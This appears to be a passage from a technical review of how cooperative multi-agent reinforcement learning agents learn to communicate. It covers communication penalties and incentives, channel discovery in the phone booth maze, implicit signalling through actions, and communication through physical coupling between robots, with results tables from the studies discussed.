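The argument also assumes that the agent has nothing better to do with the move. Cope and McBurney show what happens when it does. In their model, not signalling earns the team a reward u. They compare a team that never communicates with one that sometimes does, and ask when an optimiser that always keeps the better team would choose the second. With n equally likely states, the listener's accuracy after a signal must exceed

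u + 1/n.

With two states and u at 0.3, accuracy must jump from 50 per cent to more than 80 per cent before signalling is better than silence. Signalling less often doesn't lower this threshold, so the team cannot reach it by small improvements. A fixed penalty of 0.3 would have the same effect, since silence would again be worth 0.3 more than a signal. A lost move therefore discourages signalling less than a penalty does only when the agents can earn little without communicating, as in the T-maze with a blind listener that has no memory.

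### Why rising penalties did not make messages sparse

The rising penalties in the mazes also started at zero, but they usually took effect only after a pair was succeeding reliably and had settled on a code of about one symbol per step. The disadvantage of waiting starts to matter earlier, from the pair's first successes, when its habits are still forming.

Changing an established code may also require both agents to change together. Suppose a listener has learned to move forward when it receives a certain symbol. If the speaker stops sending that symbol in corridors, it reduces its total penalty only if the listener keeps moving anyway. If the listener stops and waits, the speaker has to send the symbol one step later, which incurs the same penalty and delays the reward. The listener has seldom experienced silence and has little reason to prepare for it, because the penalty falls on the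 speaker alone. In the situated condition, the listener can drop an unnecessary request without any change by the speaker. This account is also untested.

Penalties can work better when agents also keep training without them. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that face a communication penalty in half of their training episodes, with a marker in their observations showing whether the penalty applies. They can keep learning useful messages in the episodes without a penalty while learning to communicate less in the others. Together with a technique that repeats the last message received, this cut communication by 75 per cent with no loss of performance.

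*Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (2022) instead sets a communication budget and penalizes agents based on how far they are from a target share of it. As in the mazes, agents must reach a required level of success before moving to the next stage.

### Rewarding agents for using the channel

Eccles and colleagues gave agents an extra incentive to use the channel, rather than a penalty. Their speaking bias encourages a speaker to use all its symbols about equally often overall but to choose fairly predictably in any given situation, so its symbols have to depend on what it has seen. Their listening bias rewards a larger difference between the listener's action probabilities and those it would have if the messages it received were blank.

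Neither bias rewards success at the task. A speaker could satisfy the first by reporting something irrelevant, and most ways of reacting to messages are harmful when the speaker has no useful code. The biases only get the agents to use the channel, so that one has something to learn from even if the other is still learning to communicate.

The researchers first tested them on a one-step task. The speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener sees a second digit and must name the sum. They trained 50 pairs of agents in each condition. The second task, Treasure Hunt, has four tunnels, one of which holds a treasure. One agent can easily see which tunnel it is but cannot reach the treasure, while the other can reach it but would have to search. The table gives the share of runs that scored clearly above what agents achieve without communication.

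| Training condition | Digit sum | Treasure Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0% | 28% |
| Listening bias | 88% | 64% |
| Speaking bias | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

The digit experiment also gives direct evidence for the joint exploration problem. During training, Eccles and colleagues calculated how much each agent could gain from the channel given its partner's current behaviour. Without a bias, both agents' potential gains stayed low throughout. With the listening bias, the speaker's potential gain rose first and the listener's followed. With the speaking bias, the listener's rose first.

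Rewarding the speaker just for influencing the listener did not help. A speaker can influence a listener with symbols that have nothing to do with the digit the speaker has seen.

Bhatt and Buro (2021), in *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging For Multi-Agent Communication*, repeated the Treasure Hunt experiment with 12 runs per condition. Five runs succeeded without a bias, and all 12 succeeded with the speaking bias, with or without the listening bias. Their own method, in which the sender chooses the symbol that would make its observation most probable to a receiver reasoning from the sender's habits, succeeded in 11 of 12 runs. The benefit of pushing speakers to be informative therefore does not depend on one team's implementation.

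Agents can learn to use the channel and still end up with a poor code. In a typical successful run reported by Eccles and colleagues, the agent that could see the treasure checked only the rightmost tunnel and reported whether the treasure was there, leaving its partner to search the other three. Bhatt and Buro found a similar problem in a one-step game with three states. Ordinary learners often settled on the same fairly safe action for two of the states, so the sender had little reason to distinguish them, and the receiver lacked the information to choose better.

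Neither team penalised agents for sending messages. A bias toward speaking could in principle outweigh such a penalty early in training, but these experiments do not show how large the bias would have to be.

### Copying signals that already mean something

Listeners can also learn to respond before their partners learn to signal, if the environment provides useful signals. In Cope and McBurney's gridworld, two agents must stand on the same square to collect a resource, and sending a signal uses up a move. The resources sometimes emit signals too. An agent that learns to head towards these signals will also head towards its partner when its partner sends the same signal. In the two-state game, this would mean raising b above 0 while a is still 0.

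Cope and McBurney first evolved agents on a five-by-five grid, with ten runs in which agents could copy the resource's signal and ten in which they couldn't. Seven runs failed in each group. Copying improved the results of the successful runs but did not make success more common, the main benefit one would hope for from a remedy for the joint exploration problem.

They then used reinforcement learning on a ten-by-ten grid where resources had five signals. All ten runs in each condition succeeded. Agents that could copy one of the resources' signals earned an average of 11.90, compared with 9.84 for agents that could copy none and 8.51 for agents that had only the resources' signals. Copying also made results much more consistent. The standard deviation fell from 7.92 with no shared signals to 1.26 with one and 0.91 with all five.

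The agents that shared all five signals started improving first but finished with the lowest average, probably because a listener could not tell its partner from a resource. When agents shared only one signal, they used it more as their rewards began to rise and less once their performance levelled off. A shared signal seems most useful for starting communication, if the agents also have their own signals to move on to.

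### Learning when to open the channel

Some systems avoid much of the problem by training the content of messages and the decision to send them in different ways. *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, in which agents share lists of numbers taken from their neural networks. Gradients pass through the channel during training, so agents don't have to discover a code by trial and error. They use trial and error only to learn when to open a gate that lets messages through, and opening it isn't penalized.

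Without a price on messages, cooperating predators kept their gates open almost all the time in a task where they search a grid for a stationary prey. They sent fewer messages when their rewards were separate or competing. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, and they did so in a traffic task where cars must avoid collisions. At the hardest level, IC3Net succeeded in 72.4 per cent of episodes, against 50.2 per cent for CommNet, an earlier system that always communicates. Because IC3Net's gate was always open, the improvement cannot come from learning when to talk. Singh and colleagues attribute it to rewarding each car individually.

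In *When to Communicate*, Kaman (2026) replaced the learned gate with a fixed rule. Each agent's network produces a probability distribution over eight categories, a rough summary of its beliefs. The gate between two agents opens when their distributions differ by more than a threshold. On a 20-by-20 grid with ten predators, the best of four thresholds raised the success rate from 31 to 42 per cent, averaged over five runs. On a ten-by-ten grid, IC3Net did better than the fixed rule at every threshold.

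This is weak evidence for the new gate. IC3Net needed about 75 steps per episode in Kaman's experiments on the larger grid. Singh and colleagues had reported 52.4 steps for IC3Net and 75.0 for agents with no communication. Kaman attributes the discrepancy in IC3Net's results to unreported tuning in the original work. The new gate also opened more often than IC3Net's, so it did not achieve more with fewer messages. And an agent needs to know its partner's recent beliefs to apply the rule, which would require communication if the agents were physically separate.

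### Giving messages a meaning in advance

Another way to make learning easier is to decide what messages should be about. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two different goals on a grid when each could see only two cells away. Agents that could not communicate never succeeded. In one version with communication, agents sent a free message of 0 or 1 and had to invent its meaning. In the other, a network predicted the agent's next three steps and turned that plan into a message.

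| Grid | No messages | Learned 0-or-1 message | Message based on a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0.0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The two channels had very different capacities. A plan message contained eight symbols, each with eight possible values, so there were about 16.8 million possible messages, compared with two in the other channel. The gap might therefore reflect channel size rather than the value of a built-in subject.

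Hill and colleagues partly answer this by trying larger channels for the learned messages. Training passed a success rate of 1 per cent only when agents sent a single symbol with two or three possible values, and it failed with more values or a second symbol. The researchers suggest that the extra capacity made useful codes harder to find. But they did not try the reverse test of limiting a plan to a single 0 or 1. The agents that sent plans also had the extra machinery of a planning network, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from the content of the messages.

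Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, removed the need to invent a code. Their agents share actual observations and past actions, whose meaning is fixed, and pay 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 for each item. All agents receive the same information free one step later, so they pay only to get it sooner. The researchers tested the agents on two small benchmark tasks, Dectiger and Grid3x3, with 20 random seeds. The table gives the average reward after communication costs in ten-step episodes.

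| Task | No paid sharing | Price 0.1 | Price 0.05 | Price 0.01 | Everything shared free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dectiger | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
| Grid3x3 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Lower prices led to higher rewards in both tasks, and even at the highest price agents did no worse than they did without paid sharing. In Grid3x3, dividing the amount spent by the price gives about 22 items bought per episode at a price of 0.01, between three and four at 0.05, and none at 0.1.

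The agents' silence at the highest price looks sensible. At a price of 0.05, the items they bought raised the reward before costs by 0.35. At 0.1, the same items would have cost about 0.36, which is more than they added. In the T-maze, however, penalised speakers fell silent even though a working code would have earned twice what it cost. A price seems to do most harm when agents still have to discover what their messages mean.

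The poor result for free sharing in Grid3x3 must have a different cause. Agents can ignore extra information, so having it cannot make the best possible policy worse. The algorithm presumably failed to find a good policy with so much more information to handle, much as learning failed with the larger channels of Hill and colleagues. A moderate price may therefore sometimes help learning by limiting how much information the agents have to process.

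## What if free messages work only in certain places?

In the mazes of Kalinowska and colleagues, the agents could communicate from anywhere, but many real channels depend on position. Satellites that communicate by laser need a line of sight, and hills or walls can block a radio signal. In *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2023) studied agents that can send free messages only from certain places and must find those places. Agents trained with standard learning methods never found the channel. Agents rewarded for reaching places where messages got through found it and then learned to use it.

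### The phone booth maze

A sender and a receiver are in separate rooms. The receiver can leave by either of two exits, and only the sender knows which is correct. Both agents earn 1.0 if the receiver takes the correct exit and −0.5 if it takes the wrong one. If the receiver chooses correctly with probability p, their expected reward is

p × 1.0 − (1 − p) × 0.5 = 1.5p − 0.5.

Guessing therefore earns 0.25 on average.

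At each step, the sender can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or send one of two messages, "hint up" or "hint down". A hint changes a token that the receiver can see, but only if both agents are in working phone booths at that moment. In the main experiment, the sender's room had one working booth and two decoys, and episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

Hints are free, though each takes a step and walking to the booth takes several more. The difficulty is in finding the channel, since these delays matter little. With a discount factor of 0.99, a ten-step delay reduces the value of the correct exit from 1.0 to about 0.90, still far more than guessing earns.

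Lo and colleagues divide the problem into discovering the channel and using it. The agents must learn to reach the booths, and then agree on what the hints mean. Reaching the booths earns nothing until the agents share a code, which they can only develop once they are there. Joint exploration is also harder, because two untrained agents must happen to be in their booths at the same time. The receiver has a slight incentive to leave early, because waiting only delays an expected reward of 0.25 while the hints are meaningless. Once it has left, no hint can reach it.

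### Measuring whether a message gets through

The method relies on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It can be calculated from entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

If A is the sender's action and O is what the receiver observes next, their mutual information is

I(A; O) = H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O),

where H(A, O) is the entropy of the two taken together.

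Suppose the sender chooses between the two hints with equal probability, so H(A) is 1 bit. In a working booth, the receiver's token always matches the hint. Only two hint-token pairs can occur, and they are equally likely, so H(O) and H(A, O) are also 1 bit. In a dead booth, the token never changes, so H(O) is 0. The table also includes a booth that loses half of all hints, leaving the token at a neutral value each time.

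| Booth | H(A) | H(O) | H(A, O) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| Dead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Loses half of all hints | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 bits |

This measure depends on what the receiver observes rather than what it does, so a working booth scores 1 bit even if the receiver hasn't yet learned to respond to hints. A reward for influencing the partner's actions lacks this advantage, because the sender can't influence an untrained receiver that ignores the hints.

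### Training in two stages

In the discovery stage, the agents receive a bonus on top of the task reward:

R′ = R + βI(A; O).

Lo and colleagues set β to 2 and used a maze simulator to calculate what the receiver would observe after each of the sender's possible actions. The bonus is large in a working booth and zero in a decoy, so the designer does not have to tell the agents which booth works.

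The bonus is the same whichever action the sender takes, so it rewards the sender for being in the booth but not for sending hints. The researchers therefore also subtracted a second mutual information term from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. They calculated this term from the sender's actual action probabilities. The term is zero for a sender that stands in the booth without ever sending a hint, so training pushes the sender towards using both hints.

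Lo and colleagues say this term is highest when the sender divides its choices equally between the two hints, which is not quite right if the receiver can also tell when no hint has arrived. Silence would then act as a third message, and a sender that used all three equally often would convey log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. The difference matters little in practice here, since both versions of the term encourage frequent hints and favour neither hint over the other.

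The discovery stage also uses off-belief learning, which trains agents as if their partners' past actions had been random. This keeps the hints from taking on a meaning too early. If the booths turned out to reverse every message, for example, the agents would have no habits to unlearn.

A single step in a working booth can bring a bonus of 2 if information is measured in bits, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. Either is more than the reward for the correct exit, so agents in the discovery stage do best to stay in their booths. This prepares them well for the next stage, in which the receiver has to wait for a hint, but it also means that the bonus alone cannot produce a solution to the maze.

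After a set number of episodes, the agents switch to ordinary Q-learning and begin to develop a code. The sender's messages are now real numbers, so gradients can pass through them from the receiver back to the sender. After training, the sender can send only one of two discrete symbols. Earlier versions of this technique assumed that agents communicate at every step. Lo and colleagues adapted it by storing whole episodes in which a message got through and marking the steps where gradients could pass.

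### Results with one working booth

Lo and colleagues trained each method with four random seeds, for 12,000 episodes when testing discovery and 80,000 when testing the whole task. They compared their method with five others, including QMIX and MAA2C, which use information about the whole maze during training, and one that rewards agents for influencing their partners' actions. None of the five learned to reach the working booth within the 20-step limit, and all ended up with a reward of about 0.25, the same as guessing.

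With the information bonus and the modified loss, the sender learned to take the shortest route to the booth. After the switch to the use stage, the pairs earned well above 0.25. The receiver waited in its booth for a hint and then went to the exit the hint indicated.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the mutual information terms, the agents went back to guessing. They also guessed without gradient passing, so finding the booth was not enough for them to invent a code. Replacing off-belief learning with ordinary Q-learning in the discovery stage also reduced the reward considerably, which supports the decision to delay the code.

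Lo and colleagues gave some agents a fixed bonus whenever both were in working booths. These agents found the booths but did not concentrate on sending hints. The researchers do not report what happened when such agents went on to learn with gradient passing, which might have taught them to use the hints. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the agents needed the information terms specifically or just some reward for reaching the booths. A drawback of the fixed bonus is that the designer must already know which booths work.

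Four seeds are also too few to show how consistently the method works. Lo and colleagues plot average rewards, which could hide a split between pairs that solved the maze and pairs that were still guessing. Chauhan and Bera (2026) found this kind of split in a later experiment with 25 seeds. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, they trained simulated robots that could always send one of four free symbols. In one task, two arms moved a shared object and only one arm knew the target. Some pairs learned the task well while others mostly failed.

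| Training condition | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No messages | 49.4% |
| Learned code | 56.2% |
| Learned code, with a receiver already trained on a designed code | 85.7% |
| Designed code | 93.6% |

The learned code was not clearly better than silence, even though the channel was always open and had enough capacity for the designed code. Starting with a trained receiver helped a lot, so Chauhan and Bera conclude that the agents' main difficulty was discovering a code. This supports treating discovering a code and using it as separate problems.

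Their results also suggest that gradient passing is not always necessary. In another task, an aerial robot that could see the goal had to guide a ground vehicle to it. RIAL, a method that passes no gradients between agents, succeeded in 99.8 per cent of episodes. Gradient passing may have mattered more in the phone booth maze because messages got through so rarely there, but the tasks also differ in many other ways.

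### Choosing between three booths

Lo and colleagues also tested whether agents could find the best of several channels. In a smaller maze, the sender could use a perfect booth, a booth with a 0.4 penalty for use, or a noisy booth that lost 10, 30 or 50 per cent of hints, depending on the version. The noisy booth was closer to the sender than the perfect one.

With every method, agents learned to avoid the costly booth. Agents that received a fixed bonus for reaching any working booth usually went to the noisy one, because it was nearer and earned the same bonus. Agents with the information bonus preferred the perfect booth, but visited it less when the noisy booth lost only 10 per cent of hints. This makes sense because with two equally likely hints the noisy booth would then convey 0.9 bits, almost as much as the perfect booth.

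The experiment counted visits to each booth, not correct exits, and a noisy booth may be the better choice for leaving the maze. Hints are free, so a sender can repeat one until it gets through. If half of all hints are lost, this takes two attempts on average, one more than in the perfect booth. A noisy booth more than one step closer would therefore deliver the hint sooner on average.

Lo and colleagues could have tested message costs by making the costly booth the only one, but they do not report doing so. A pair that used it once and then took the correct exit would have earned 0.6 before discounting, compared with 0.25 for guessing. The discovery bonus is also larger than the cost, so it might have kept agents using the booth until they had a code. The penalised speakers in the earlier mazes often stopped sending messages before they had one.

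### What the designer still has to supply

The method works without telling agents where the channel is, but it assumes a simulator that can work out the effects of actions the sender did not take. Lo and colleagues also gave the agents an exact model for estimating what they could not see. The designer must choose when to switch from discovering the channel to using it. The researchers found a suitable point by experiment, and they suggest that a future version could switch automatically once agents reliably reach places with high mutual information.

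All the tests used small phone booth mazes with two hints. The booths, including the decoys, stayed in the same places throughout training, so agents could learn a fixed route. The experiments do not show that the agents could find a working booth in a new maze without further training.

The separate rooms also made the channel easier to identify. If the receiver could see the sender, every move the sender made would change the receiver's observations. Four equally likely visible movements would convey 2 bits, twice as much as a choice between two equally likely hints, so the bonus could encourage the sender to walk around in view of the receiver instead of going to the booth. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that other changes in the receiver's observations, or delays between sending and receiving a message, could distort the measure.

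### Later work

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have removed all these requirements while still making agents both find an unknown channel and invent a code for it. Several studies have relaxed one requirement by simplifying another part of the problem.

In *IR2*, Tan, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained robots to explore large sites where they could share maps only within radio range. The robots learned when to separate and when to meet again. One of the rewards encouraged a robot to approach a partner that lacked part of its map, much as the booth bonus encouraged agents to go where they could communicate. In simulated corridors, robots trained with this reward and the matching observations finished exploring within the time limit in 94 per cent of tests, compared with 79 per cent for robots trained without them. The learned policy also ran on three physical robots. But the robots always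 exchanged the same kinds of data, so they did not need to invent a code.

*Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (Rossano, Lim and How, 2026) explicitly models the cost of reaching a channel. Its robots calculate places where two of them can communicate if both are present. When a scheduled opportunity approaches, each robot estimates how long the detour would take and how much it could explore on the way, and goes only if the cost is low enough. This reduced exploration time by up to 23 per cent compared with existing strategies. The robots plan these trips instead of learning to make them, and the designer supplies the rules for when communication is possible.

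Other methods also rely on the designer to specify the channel. In *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) choose in advance which actions can carry messages. According to *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), the designer must also define the connections in networked systems, where agents communicate only with certain neighbours. These connections can depend on distance and change as agents move, but the agents do not have to discover the rule that sets them.

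Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, come closest to removing the need for a simulator. Two agents move around a circle and receive a signal when they cross each other, a fixed object or a "shadow" that follows the other agent at a distance. Only a direct meeting produces a signal for both agents. Each agent uses its last 20 four-step sequences to estimate the mutual information between the signals it causes and those it receives while standing still. Agents rewarded for increasing this information learned to spend more time interacting with each other than with the shadow or the object, so they could identify two-way contact from experience alone. However, the researchers chose by hand which events to count, and a response had to come almost immediately to earn a reward.

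## Can actions and shared objects replace a message channel?

Most of the agents discussed so far communicated through a channel that the designer had added to the task. An agent can also inform a partner through any action that the partner can see or whose effects it can feel. This works well when the informative action sacrifices little reward, or when two agents' bodies are joined so firmly that neither agent needs a message. But the agents usually have to learn what the actions mean, which can be as hard as learning a code of symbols.

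### How a move reveals a goal

Suppose a guide stands in the middle of the bottom row of a five-by-five grid while a follower watches. The goal is equally likely to be in the top left or top right corner, and only the guide knows which. After each move, the follower can update its belief with Bayes' rule:

P(left | move) = P(move | left) / [P(move | left) + P(move | right)].

Each corner has 15 shortest routes of six moves, and five of them begin with a sideways move. A guide that picks one of these routes at random starts with an upward move two thirds of the time, whichever corner it is heading for, so an upward first move leaves the follower's belief at 0.5. A move to the left raises the follower's belief in the left corner to 1, because a guide heading right would never go left. The guide can always make its sideways moves first, which reveals the corner without lengthening the route.

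Informing the follower becomes costly when the shortest routes to both goals start the same way. Suppose both goals are straight ahead of the guide, one four steps away and the other six. The follower has to go six steps in one direction or six in the opposite direction, depending on the goal. The team loses a point for every step until the guide arrives, and another for every step until the follower arrives.

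If the guide walks straight ahead, the follower can't identify the goal until the fifth step, when the guide either stops or keeps going. The follower then needs six more steps and arrives after 11. Guessing is no better on average, since it takes six steps if the guess is right and 16 if it is wrong. If the guide instead begins with a sideways step whenever the goal is the far one, its own route lengthens from six steps to eight, but the follower knows the goal after one step and arrives after seven.

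| Guide's plan | Guide's average steps | Follower's steps | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go straight | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Sidestep first if the goal is far | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Pause for a step if the goal is far | 5.5 | 7 | 12.5 |

The detour is worthwhile here, but it wouldn't be if the penalty for each of the guide's steps were more than four times the follower's. The pause carries a smaller penalty and has the same opportunity cost as a request in the situated mazes. Neither the sidestep nor the pause points towards the far goal, so the agents have to agree on what each means, as they would with an arbitrary symbol.

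### Learning to act informatively

*Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to explain why agents may never agree on which action stands for which message. A sender learns which of two equally likely messages it should convey, then takes an action worth 4, 3 or 0. The receiver sees the action and guesses the message, and a correct guess earns the team a further ζ. If the sender always takes the action worth 4, the team's expected return is 4 + ζ/2. If it uses the action worth 4 for one message and the action worth 3 for the other, the expected return is 3.5 + ζ, which is higher whenever ζ is above 1.

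With ζ at 10, these totals are 9 and 13.5. But a sender that first learns to maximise its immediate reward will always take the action worth 4, and a receiver that sees the same action every time learns to ignore it. The sender then has no reason to change. This is the babbling outcome from the two-state game, except that here the sender also gets a slightly higher reward for not signalling.

In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to predict an agent's private information from its past actions. The agent earns a bonus when its latest action makes this prediction more accurate than after any earlier action. If the bonus used natural logarithms, a guide that raised the follower's belief in the correct corner from 0.5 to 1 would earn ln 2, or about 0.69, times a weight that the designer chooses.

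In one of their tasks, a guide knows which of three landmarks is the goal and a listener does not. With the bonus, the guide learned to move to the goal and the listener learned to follow. Without it, the listener ignored the guide and went to the middle of the three landmarks. The reward depended only on the listener's distance from the goal, so the guide could move anywhere at no cost. Its movements were effectively cheap talk, and the agents trained without the bonus failed because they did not discover a code.

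Tian and colleagues also trained pairs of agents to bid in a simplified form of bridge, where a bid informs the partner but may also commit the pair to a contract. Agents with the bonus learned more slowly at first than agents without it, but ended up bidding better.

### Setting some actions aside as signals

The Implicit Channel Protocol, which Wang and colleagues first released in November 2024, reserves certain actions for communication. These "scouting actions" either have little effect on the world or have much the same effect whichever one the agent chooses. Hints in the cooperative card game Hanabi are an example. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and every hint uses up one token whatever it reveals.

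A hint can inform both through what it reveals under the rules of the game and through the player's choice of that hint over the others. In Wang and colleagues' Guessing Numbers task, for example, each of three agents has a digit that only the other two can see. On its turn, an agent either guesses its own digit or gives a public hint, which reveals whether one of the seven segments of another agent's digit would be lit on a calculator display. The state of a segment conveys at most 1 bit, but the choice among 14 possible hints can convey up to log₂ 14, or 3.8 bits, which is more than the 3.3 needed to identify a digit.

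Under the protocol, each agent first chooses between a regular action and "send information". If it decides to send, a separate message policy selects a message, and a fixed map converts the message into a scouting action. The other agents know the map and reverse it to recover the message.

In the first of two training methods, Wang and colleagues draw a random one-to-one map before training starts. This map only relabels the actions, so the agents still have to learn what each message should stand for. Gradients help them learn this by passing from the receivers back to the sender, as they did in the phone booth maze.

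In the second scheme, the agents first learn to communicate through a free channel, in a version of the task without scouting actions. The designer then maps their messages to scouting actions, and the agents continue training in the original task. They can therefore develop a code before sending a message uses up a move.

Some versions also inform several partners at once using a "hat mapping", named after puzzles in which people deduce the colour of their own hats. Suppose a sender wants to give three partners the messages 2, 5 and 3, and each partner can work out the messages meant for the other two. The sender broadcasts the sum modulo 8, which is 2. The second partner recovers its own message by subtracting 2 and 3, which gives −3, or 5 modulo 8.

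| Task | Measure | With the protocol | Comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing Numbers | Average steps to finish | 8.63 | About 12.4 |
| Revealing Goals | Score relative to comparison | 2.17 | 1 |
| Hanabi, four players | Average score out of 25 | 24.91 | 23.81 |
| Hanabi, four players | Games with a perfect score | 91% | 41.45% |

All the methods eventually guessed the digits in Guessing Numbers, so the protocol mainly reduced the number of hints. Three of the steps are guesses, which leaves about 5.6 hints with the protocol and 9.4 without it. Each hint lowers the reward by 0.1 and a correct guess adds 10, so the difference in reward is small. The agents could have finished in five steps. One agent could use its choice of hint to broadcast the sum of the other two digits modulo 10, from which both partners could work out their own digits, and a second hint could tell the first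 agent its digit.

Revealing Goals is closer to the mazes. Four agents move on a five-by-five grid whose edges wrap around, and each can see every goal except its own. At each step, an agent either moves or reveals a neighbouring cell to everyone. The team earns 1 whenever an agent reaches its goal, and that agent then gets a new goal. The version with a random map scored 2.17 times as much as ordinary learners with the same eight actions. This is good evidence that agents can benefit from signalling even when it means giving up a move, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the protocol from that of the gradients used to train it.

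The best Hanabi result came from a delayed map combined with the hat mapping. It came close to the best known play, an average of 24.96 already achieved by a search-based program. But Wang and colleagues report the best runs from more than three random seeds, so it is hard to judge how consistently the method works.

Agents were also tested with an added free channel, which let them broadcast a message and take an action in the same step. This would be the most direct test of whether actions can replace cheap talk, but the paper presents the results only in graphs for Guessing Numbers and Revealing Goals, and doesn't quantify the gap between the free channel and the protocol.

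The protocol depends on having actions that barely affect the world. An agent in a plain maze has no such actions, except perhaps standing still. Even in Hanabi, the two kinds of information in a hint interfere. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the map six times and retrained the agents' play, some maps worked better than others because the hints also revealed different cards. Wittner reports that implicit communication often performs worse than explicit channels because each action has to serve both the task and the partner.

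### Hiding messages in ordinary behaviour

An agent with several equally good actions can send a message by choosing among them. Sokota and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. They first train a policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible, with a setting that balances the two. The message then determines choices that the policy would otherwise have made at random.

Suppose the policy goes left at a junction with probability 0.75, and the sender has two equally likely messages. The sender can always go left for the first message and go left half the time for the second, which keeps the overall probability of going left at 0.75. A right turn then identifies the second message, while a left turn raises the probability of the first from 0.5 to about 0.67. Both agents update these probabilities and repeat the calculation at the next step.

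Sokota and colleagues prove that the expected reward equals that of the original policy, because the average behaviour stays the same. Any loss of reward comes from making the original policy more random than it would otherwise be.

In the grid task, a sender has eight steps to cross a four-by-four grid from corner to corner. The shortest routes take six moves, and there are 20 of them, so the sender could convey any of 20 messages without a detour. The two spare steps allow many more. With 8 or 32 possible messages, the new method did well, as did ordinary reinforcement learning, which had a receiver that decoded perfectly. With 128, ordinary reinforcement learning conveyed the correct message only slightly more than half the time, while the new method remained at or near the optimum.

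The method also worked in much longer tasks. A sender balancing a pole on a cart conveyed a black-and-white image of 256 pixels, and one playing the video game Pong conveyed an image of 484 pixels. At suitable settings, the receiver recovered every pixel and the sender still earned the maximum reward. When random actions replaced 5 per cent of the sender's choices, the cart-pole image had small errors. The Pong sender still conveyed its image perfectly but won only about 80 per cent of its games.

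These senders and receivers both had the original policy and the procedure for linking messages to actions, so they did not have to discover a code. The method shows how much an agent can communicate through its actions, but not whether two untrained agents would learn to do it. The receiver also saw every action directly.

Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, study a harder case in which the receiver sees only the states that result from the sender's actions. They prove that the channel's capacity is a concave function of the reward the sender must maintain, so each further unit of reward the sender gives up adds no more capacity than the one before. In a simple ball-catching game, error-free communication at 0.2 bits per step reduced the average reward from 1.66 to 1.5. At the same rate, allowing one wrong bit in 10,000 raised the average reward to 1.6.

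### When agents share an object

Agents can also coordinate by watching each other. Grupen, Lee and Selman (2020), in *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems*, trained simulated predators to chase a prey that became faster relative to them. Without a message channel, predators that could see one another outperformed a hand-built encircling strategy by a growing margin as the prey's advantage increased. Predators that could not see their teammates did worse. But hiding teammates removes information about their positions as well as any signals, so the comparison cannot establish that the predators were signalling.

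Chauhan and Bera asked whether agents still need a message channel when they can feel each other's movements. In each of their three tasks, one robot sees which of four targets is correct and the other does not. The tasks differ in how the robots are physically connected. In what they call zero coupling, an aerial robot guides a ground vehicle without touching it. In partial coupling, two arms hold a bar by friction, and the uninformed arm cannot see the bar or its partner's hand. In rigid coupling, two humanoids carry a box by fixed handles, so each constantly feels the other's movements.

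The informed robot could send one of four free symbols (2 bits) at each decision. In one condition it used a designed code for the target's location, and in another it had to learn its own code. The two channels therefore had equal capacity, unlike those in the grid experiment by Hill and colleagues. The table gives average success rates over 25 seeds.

| Coupling | Designed code | Learned code | No messages |
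|---|---|---|---|
| None: aerial robot and ground vehicle | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Partial: two arms and a bar | 0.936 | 0.562 | 0.494 |
| Rigid: two humanoids and a box | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

With rigid coupling, the shared object replaced the message channel. Silent pairs already succeeded almost every time, so no channel improved on silence. Chauhan and Bera explain that each humanoid's sense of its own body already carries the information a message would provide. The informed humanoid might also have steered the box while its partner held on, in which case the partner never had to learn the target.

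With no coupling, both codes worked. The score of zero without messages exaggerates the benefit of communication, because the ground vehicle learned to stand still. A fairer baseline is a scripted vehicle that drove to one of the four areas at random, which succeeded in 24.2 per cent of episodes. Seven published methods for learning to communicate each succeeded in at least 93 per cent of episodes in this task. However, receivers from one run of Chauhan and Bera's own method mostly could not interpret codes from another run.

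The designed and learned codes differed most in the partially coupled arms. The designed code's advantage over silence was 0.441. The learned code's was only 0.068, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.202, and could easily be chance. Runs with the learned code fell into two clusters, as did silent runs, so averages describe a typical run poorly. The average over the middle half of runs was 1.000 with the designed code, 0.482 with the learned code and 0.368 with silence.

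A weak learning method explains only part of this gap. On the same task, RIAL reached 0.691 and did better than silence, but ST-DRU, another established method, reached 0.486 and was no better than silence. Chauhan and Bera also did 11 runs with a training algorithm whose central evaluator sees both agents' information, and the learned code succeeded 53.1 per cent of the time.

It is less certain that coupling itself causes these differences, because the three tasks also use different robots, objects and targets. Chauhan and Bera built the arm task so that they could hide or reveal the bar while keeping everything else the same, but they ran it only with the bar hidden. Running it with the bar visible would test directly whether seeing a shared object makes messages unnecessary.

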